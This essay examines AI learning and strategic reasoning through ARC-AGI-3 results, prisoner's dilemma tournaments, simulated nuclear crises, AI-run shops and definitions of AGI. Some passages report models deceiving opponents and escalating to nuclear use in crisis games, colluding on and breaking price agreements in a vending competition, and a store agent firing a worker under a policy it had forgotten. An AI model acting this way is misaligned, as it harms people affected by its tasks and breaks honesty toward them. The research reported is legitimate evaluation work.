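### Whether context and notes count as learning

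Sutton thinks it is obvious that language models don't learn in use, because "their weights never change". His interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggests seeing the weights as holding skills everyone needs and the context as holding what is specific to each user. Javed accepts that new context changes a model's predictions. But he thinks the model is only using an ability it acquired in training, and still needs to be able to update its weights.

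Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments provide some of the best evidence for Huang's view. During a run, a model with fixed weights does an experiment and uses the result to design the next one. In 43% of its runs, Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. If an employee improved this way over several days, we would say she was learning. The improvement would normally disappear when the context ended, but an agent that wrote down its findings could start the next project with them. It is therefore too strong to say that deployed systems learn "essentially nothing", at least when they can keep notes.

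Sutton and Javed's argument is stronger for lessons that are hard to put into words. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. Written instructions wouldn't have spared them the practice. Similarly, an agent could fill a file with advice about flying a drone by echolocation and still be unable to do it if its weights didn't already contain something close to the skill, and a longer context wouldn't necessarily help.

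Dupoux and colleagues would also object that people still decide how these systems learn, but their own proposal doesn't require a learner to invent its methods. They sketch a controller, System M, that would switch a machine between learning by observation and learning by action, depending on signals such as its uncertainty. They suggest fixing the controller's basic rules in advance, much as evolution gave infants an interest in faces. If that counts as autonomous learning, a built-in reward for learning progress shouldn't disqualify a machine. The agents described here fall short instead because people usually provide the problems and the test of success, and because what an agent learns while working rarely changes its weights.

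An experiment could test how much that last limitation matters. A company could give the same unfamiliar job to a new employee and an agent that keeps lasting notes, and test both regularly on fresh cases for several months. If the agent stopped improving while the employee continued to improve, and reorganising the agent's notes didn't help, that would be good evidence that the agent needed to change its weights. If the agent improved as much as the employee, it would be hard to argue that it hadn't learned the job.

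## Learning an unfamiliar task without instructions: the ARC-AGI-3 test

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI systems could work out what to do in unfamiliar situations. The test consists of 135 puzzle games with no stated rules or objective. Giving an agent an unfamiliar job for several months would be slow and expensive, but a game can pose a similar problem in minutes.

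The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which changes only when the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player is not told what the controls do or what the goal is. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to work out that one key turns a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner.

The paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), lists four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In cd82, players explore by pressing keys to see what they do, and model the game by working out that the container's direction determines where the paint goes. They set a goal by realising that the pattern in the corner is the target, then have to plan the right turns and dips and correct any mistakes.

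Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so that outside knowledge won't help. They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

### Human players and memorised answers

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and usually tried about nine in a 90-minute session. The foundation paid them at least $115, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

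ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one of these games solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, and the public games are easier than the rest.

The other 110 games are private, so that developers can't train models on the answers. The foundation uses 55 of them to test companies' models, with a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. It reserves the other 55 for its competition. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. The foundation never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to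 show how little such a score can mean. It also tested the games against random play. Apart from some opening levels, a player pressing keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

These safeguards work less well against a developer that trains a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier tests, which used static puzzles. In one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colours that the numbers stood for, although the prompt didn't explain which number meant which colour. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has trained its model on games similar to the new ones.

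### Counting moves

An agent gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 12 actions scores (10/12)² = 69%, one that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In practice, the last agent would probably score zero, because the paper describes a rule that stops an agent at five times the human count. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason or run code for any length of time between them.

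Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, so the weights add up to 21. An agent that matches the baseline on five levels and takes 12 actions instead of 10 on the sixth scores (15 + 6 × 0.69) / 21 = 91%. If it never finishes the sixth level, it scores 15/21 = 71%. The overall score is the average across games.

*Measuring Human Performance* reports that ARC Prize changed its human baseline in April from the second-best player on each level to the median, partly because an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route on at least one level. The April version of the paper evidently kept the old description in one section, while another section uses the "upper-median" player. The September report on Astra uses the median among people who completed the level. When an even number of people finish a level, ARC Prize's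 *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline at the slower of the middle two.

The change can raise a good player's score considerably. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 26 and 40 actions. An agent that takes 20 would have scored (14/20)² = 49% under the old rule, but scores 100% under the new one. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so an agent can make up for a slow level with fast ones. An agent can therefore score 100% overall without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as meaning that it did.

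In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user complains that the scoring guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman ones. The complaint has some merit, since the baseline ignores everyone who got stuck. But this exclusion makes the baseline harder for a machine to beat, so it can't explain why a machine scores well.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the test came out, the leading models all scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when the foundation ran it in one harness and 99.9% in another.

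The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write down, and it loses its private reasoning after each move. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and compact the record when it gets long.

The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives each run's score and its total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

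| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

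Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter, and the differences between 98% and 99.9% may well be chance. It matters a great deal in the standard harness, though not consistently, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. If the "none" setting means that the model produced almost no private reasoning, keeping that reasoning can't explain most of the adapter's advantage at that setting, and a fuller record of earlier moves probably does.

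Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter run at maximum effort, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even after learning to win. However, the best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human players received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

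TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, both from the standard harness. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is still enormous.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Scores still differ widely on the standard harness, where *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 first with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. In the foundation's own competition, whose winning entries can run offline, the best system reached 72.56%.

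### How Astra played, and how earlier models failed

Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In a game with coloured arms that grow and shrink, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or a turn number with the player's position and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. The notes were in effect a small model of the game, covering where things were, how they affected one another and what had to happen next.

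In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so these runs can't be fairly compared with theirs, but they show Astra building a theory of the game, testing it and extending it.

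Five months earlier, the best models had identified many of the same facts but made little use of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and had observed another key dip the container in paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan to copy the pattern.

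Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. Early success could reinforce a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game using the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but failed to commit to it.

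Forgetting may explain some of these failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 when OpenAI retained its reasoning and switched on compaction. No leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. A model that loses the reasons for its theories will find it hard to keep the good ones and drop the bad ones. Forgetting doesn't explain every failure, though, since Opus 4.7 seems to have remembered its mistaken teleporting theory and stuck to it.

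### Whether the harness belongs to the system

ARC Prize at first left custom harnesses out of its official scores, on the grounds that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task. That is a good reason to exclude a harness containing hints about the games, but a weaker reason to exclude one that lets a model remember its own reasoning. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so Astra with the adapter played under conditions closer to theirs. The adapter contains nothing specific to the test, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. The 99.9% is therefore the better measure of whether an AI agent can learn these games as efficiently as people.

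The 62.7% score allows a fair comparison between companies' models. It also measures how well a model decides what to write down, a skill that matters on long tasks outside games too. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

A harness can also supply a method. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the harness has a model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to search for a plan. If a move has an unexpected result, the harness cancels the rest of the plan. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, up from 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding harness. The researchers then removed parts of the system and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. Its score fell from 72.9% to 52.4% when the harness no longer cancelled plans after unexpected results, and to 58.8% when the model had to write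 its theory in prose instead of as a program.

Schema's designers built in their view of how to investigate a game, though not how any particular game works. They therefore deserve some of the credit for the 99.2% when it is used as evidence that the model can direct its own learning. Who thought of the method doesn't matter if the claim is about what the whole agent can do.

Stronger models seem to need less of this guidance. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared versions of a coding agent that had to follow more or fewer such procedures. A better model or more reasoning often made more difference than the procedures. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline while keeping only a written description of each game, though it could still run code. Rodionov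 cautions that Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen them in training. The same caution applies to the 100% that NVIDIA (2026) scored on the public games with Opus 5 in its own harness. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% is for private games.

### Finding an objective is less than choosing one

In ARC-AGI-3, the designers choose the goal and the model has to work out what it is. The prompt in the paper reads, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Astra has to find out which arrangement of coloured cells the designers counted as winning, and the level ends when it gets there. ARC Prize's description of goal-setting makes this sound like a form of independence. The paper connects it with an agent's "own intrinsic drive", and a later announcement, ARC Prize (2026), describes it as the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". Astra's task is closer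 to that of a new employee who works out what her manager wants from his reactions, which is clever and useful but isn't the same as choosing her own job.

A game could come closer to testing choice if it had several possible endings and rewarded none of them. An investigator could see whether an agent adopted one ending and kept pursuing it after the layout changed to make another easier to reach.

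The results are better evidence of self-directed learning. Within a game, Astra decides what to try, gathers its own experience, tests its predictions and uses what it has learned on later levels. This goes well beyond practising on problems that people have selected. However, the game provides a reliable sign of success. The notes also last only until the game ends, so the test doesn't show whether playing one game makes Astra better at the next.

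The games are also unusually easy to learn from because they are deterministic. A single experiment can settle a rule, whereas a customer might react differently to the same email from one day to the next. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and each game has a fixed end. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and openness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of working out somebody else's rules.

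## Testing for strategic reasoning

Strategic reasoning matters when the result depends partly on other parties' choices. An ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't require it, because a player who has learned the rules can plan the rest of the game without predicting what anyone else will do.

Suppose a café manager is thinking of cutting her prices and has a rival across the street. To act strategically, she needs a model of the rival, such as an expectation that it will probably match any cut. She also needs a plan that depends on what the rival does, such as restoring the old price if it follows. She should choose differently if the rival is about to close, or if one bad month would bankrupt her. If her plan takes a year, she has to remember months later what she decided. A fixed rule like "always match the rival's price" could look strategic in one situation, so a good test changes the situation and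 checks whether the behaviour changes in the right direction.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which such a change has a calculable effect. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, although both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

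Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the opponent plays Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Let *δ* be the chance of another round after each one. A player who always cooperates gets 3 points in every round, while a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Their expected totals are:

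always cooperating: 3 / (1 − *δ*)

always defecting: 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If the match has a 25% chance of ending after each round, *δ* is 0.75, and cooperating earns 12 points while defecting earns 8. If the chance of ending is 75%, *δ* is 0.25, and cooperating earns 4 points while defecting earns about 5.3.

A strategic player should therefore behave differently in these two matches. Even in the longer one, cooperating isn't always best, because defecting still scores higher against someone who always cooperates. The change in a player's behavior between the matches is better evidence of strategic reasoning than the amount of cooperation in either.

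### Language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played against each other and against classic strategies. These strategies included Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and a Bayesian program that estimates which strategy it is facing and plays the best response.

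Most of the tournaments started with 24 players, two copies of each of twelve strategies. Every player met every other, which made 276 matches. High-scoring strategies could then gain copies and low-scoring ones could lose them, and the process continued for five phases. Before each move, a language model received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the history of moves. It was told to maximise its total score and had to write a reason before choosing. The models made 31,949 decisions in all.

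The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini changed its play much as the calculation predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperating was least advantageous, and it had died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament. That tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini and eight of a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting. In the 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two. Both did worse than the Bayesian program, which finished with seven copies using a fairly simple method of working out what the opponent was doing.

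The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku. Claude went back to cooperating 62.6% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these differences "strategic fingerprints".

They also had two language models classify a tenth of the stated reasons. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 95% of them and GPT-4o mini in about 76%. Both discussed the opponent in roughly three quarters. When the chance of the match ending was 75%, Gemini nearly always mentioned it and discussed the opponent much less often, which makes sense because the opponent would seldom get to reply. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance but cooperated anyway, saying this "could foster trust".

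The evidence that Gemini adjusts to the horizon is good but narrow. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the models were small even for 2025. They also told the models how likely the game was to end, so Gemini had to use that information but not discover it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action and chose its own from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

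The table gives wins and losses, leaving out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one crisis, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win all the mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its reasoning took into account that restraint is worth less when no later turns remain in which to benefit from it.

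Payne acknowledges that the number of games is small. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6% of the time. He also can't fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. In one scenario with a deadline, the players were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that defeat would end the country's independence. However, Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier rounds of the annihilation scenario without an enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

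The forecasts are a more direct test of whether the models understood their opponents. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war, Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. The wide margin makes these results less impressive, because a forecast of a border raid, at 50 points, would count as correct for any conventional attack. Simply predicting that the opponent would repeat its last action might also do fairly well.

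Cases where the opponent changed course are therefore more revealing, and the models sometimes failed badly in them. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2, which had almost nothing left to lose, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had learned how GPT-5.2 usually behaved but hadn't allowed enough for how the deadline would change GPT-5.2's incentives.

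Payne also found that the models sometimes deceived their opponents.

The escalation results have caused the widest alarm. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally escalated an action beyond what the player intended. But the game rewarded escalation, and players read in their briefings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. A player trying to win under those conditions would rarely concede. The results show how these models try to win such a game, and are much weaker evidence of what they would do if their goal were to avoid a war.

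### Cicero and the source of a strategy

In 2022, well before these studies, Meta's Cicero reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in an anonymous online league (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Over 40 games, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

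Cicero combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning algorithms. It inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations, and wrote messages that served its plans. The system as a whole reasoned strategically, but its success doesn't show that the language model could have done so alone. In Payne's studies, the language model chose the moves itself, although in the crisis game it was guided by having to make an assessment and a forecast first.

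### Running a business

Running a business also tests whether a system can follow a plan for long enough. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the sale. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has built some of the best-known tests of this kind, in which an agent runs a vending machine.

Early agents often failed because they lost track of the facts. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its orders had arrived before they had, and so couldn't restock its vending machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, it sent an urgent complaint about "unauthorized" charges.

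The later version is harder. It lasts a full simulated year, includes suppliers that work against the agent, and averages the score over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs has also made agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the results in August. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ran rival machines for a year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

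The price agreement resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since each seller gains by undercutting the others but all lose if everyone does. Sol may have broken the agreement strategically, or it may have lost track of it, as earlier agents lost track of their orders. To find out, an investigator could vary how soon the other sellers would notice a price cut. A strategic seller should undercut more often when the others would take longer to notice, while a forgetful one should undercut about equally often regardless of the delay.

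Such comparisons are easier when the rest of the simulation stays the same. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models write the suppliers' replies in the vending tests, so two runs can differ even if the agent does the same thing in both. Its own simulation keeps the negotiation but makes the suppliers' economics reproducible.

Agents can do much of the work of running a real business, but they make ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, $21,000 and a café to run in Stockholm. Mona advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any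 dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona no longer had access to its past orders once they fell outside its context window.

Something similar happened in a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, another Andon Labs agent. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

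New shops and cafés often lose money under human managers too, and some of Mona's spending was on setup. Without a comparison to a human running a similar business on the same budget, the losses are weak evidence about strategic ability. The forgotten orders and policy are better evidence, because they show agents failing to act consistently with their own earlier decisions. An agent can be good at predicting a rival's next move and still fail at this.

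### Recalled strategies, stated reasons and wording

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that plays well may only be repeating advice. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the training text can't have covered these particular opponents and random match lengths, and that models with access to the same literature played very differently. But "cooperate in long games and defect in short ones" is textbook advice that applies to new opponents too, and two models could have learned different advice. Gemini once cooperated in the 75% tournament partly because Tit for Tat had "proven to be highly effective". It had also miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33.

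Changing the payoffs would help distinguish recall from reasoning. If the match has a 60% chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so cooperation can't last. But if defecting alone earns 4 points instead of 5, the threshold falls to (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 0.33, and cooperation becomes worthwhile against Grim Trigger. A player repeating a rule about short games would behave the same in both versions, while one that worked out the incentives should cooperate more in the second. The investigator could also present the game as an unfamiliar story, such as two farmers sharing a well, so the model is less likely to recognise it.

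Another objection is that the stated reasons may not drive the choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros think they do, since the model writes the reason first and the reasons correlate with the moves. After an opponent defected, GPT-4o mini retaliated 76.2% of the time when it discussed the opponent's strategy and never when it didn't. But an inclination to retaliate could have produced both the discussion and the retaliation. The models' mistakes are somewhat better evidence that the reasons affect the choices. When Gemini wrongly estimated four rounds, it made a rare decision to cooperate, which would have made more sense if the estimate had been right.

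In the nuclear crises, the models' actions sometimes did not match their stated reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that its rivals might take its restraint for weakness, but still held back. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn.

An investigator could test whether a model's written reasoning influences its choice by editing the reasoning before the model chooses. Suppose Gemini correctly writes that a match will last 1.33 rounds on average, and the investigator changes this to four. If Gemini then cooperates, and rewording the passage without changing the number has no such effect, the written reasoning influences the choice. If the edit makes no difference, people can't rely on the stated reasons to understand the strategy. The play could still be strategic, since chess engines play very well without producing explanations of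 their moves.

Sensitivity to wording is a problem especially for the crisis games. Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended heavily on the framing of the scenario. A better experiment would run every crisis with and without a deadline, in several wordings. A strategic player should respond to the deadline in every version, but hardly at all to changes in wording that leave the incentives the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, the investigator could also avoid telling the models the chance that a match will end and let them learn it from the length of earlier matches.

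Payne's studies didn't include these experiments, so their results leave all three objections open.

### Why skill doesn't make the aim the system's own

The models in these tests, like the agents in the car sale, pursued aims that people had given them. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their scores, and Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café. Pursuing such an aim cleverly doesn't show that a model would have chosen it, because the model might pursue a different aim just as cleverly if told to.

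A model may reveal more about its own dispositions when it fails to serve its assigned aim. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated without being told to, and this lowered its chances of survival. Payne similarly thinks that GPT-5.2 prioritized avoiding escalation over winning when it had no deadline. He suspects that training with human feedback produced this restraint, though he accepts that he can't prove it from outside OpenAI.

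Poor calculation is another possible explanation, at least for GPT-4o mini. An investigator could ask it, outside the tournament, which move earns more when a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round. If it answered wrongly, its cooperation was probably a mistake. If it answered correctly but still cooperated in the tournament, something other than the score was influencing it, perhaps a preference for cooperation or only a habit from training.

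## Choosing a definition of general intelligence and scoring a system by it

A system can learn unfamiliar games or outwit its rivals without being generally intelligent, and how much more it has to do depends on the definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but can do less, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means the ability to do things or to learn them. Definitions of AGI differ on this point and on which tasks matter.

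### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess opponent or a warehouse. To turn the definition into a number, they add up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

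Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. *V* is the agent's expected reward in that environment, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only two environments. In the simple one, where *K* is 3, the same button always gives the reward. In the complicated one, where *K* is 6, the rewarded button changes according to a pattern. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent whose expected reward is 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.114. Another agent has mastered the pattern, and its expected rewards are 0.6 and 1.0, but it scores only 0.6/8 + 1/64 = 0.091.

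Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their broad approach but rejects this justification. The objection matters because the weights can determine which agent scores higher. A program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the pattern, the program for the complicated environment might be only 2 bits long. The environment's weight would then be 1/4, and the two agents would score 0.138 and 0.325, reversing their order.

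The definition doesn't favour human skills or depend on how an agent gets its results. But Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can approach the true value of the full sum but never reach it, which makes a practical test hard to build. The measure also has no threshold, so even an exact score wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI.

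### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen. If two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the faster learner is more intelligent, unless they had a head start, such as knowing a similar game. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, builds on this idea by defining AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

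This gives no credit for skills a system already has, although an employer may care about little else. "As efficiently as a human" also has no single meaning, because it depends on which resource is measured. Astra needs fewer moves than most people to learn an ARC-AGI-3 game, but it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that text counts as experience, Astra is a very inefficient learner. Energy is another possible measure. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity on one game, whereas Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because Astra's price covers much more than electricity.

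### Doing valuable work

Under OpenAI's charter, a system is generally intelligent if it is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This standard measures something that matters to nearly everyone. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that it contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions determine which work counts as valuable. The standard leaves out anything people do well for little or no pay, such as caring for a relative.

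The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who each earn $100,000 and 60 cleaners and carers who each earn $30,000. A system that outperforms all the office workers but no one else outperforms people at 40% of the jobs, which account for 69% of total pay. It meets the definition only if work is measured by pay rather than by number of jobs.

A simpler economic standard is how much money a system earns. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used $100 billion in profit as the test for AGI, according to Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025). In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues reject such tests because a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions.

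### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale that rates performance separately from generality. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of its upper levels, a Competent AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. An Emerging AGI, the level below these, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The Go-playing program AlphaGo performs at the Virtuoso level, but only in a narrow domain. Autonomy has its own scale, running from a tool that a person controls throughout to an agent that works alone, so a person could still use an Expert system as a tool.

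The scale makes claims easier to compare, but applying it requires a list of tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the proposal doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them make a system general, or how to compare its performance with that of humans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. A system that could practise law, medicine and accountancy but do nothing else would fit neither description well.

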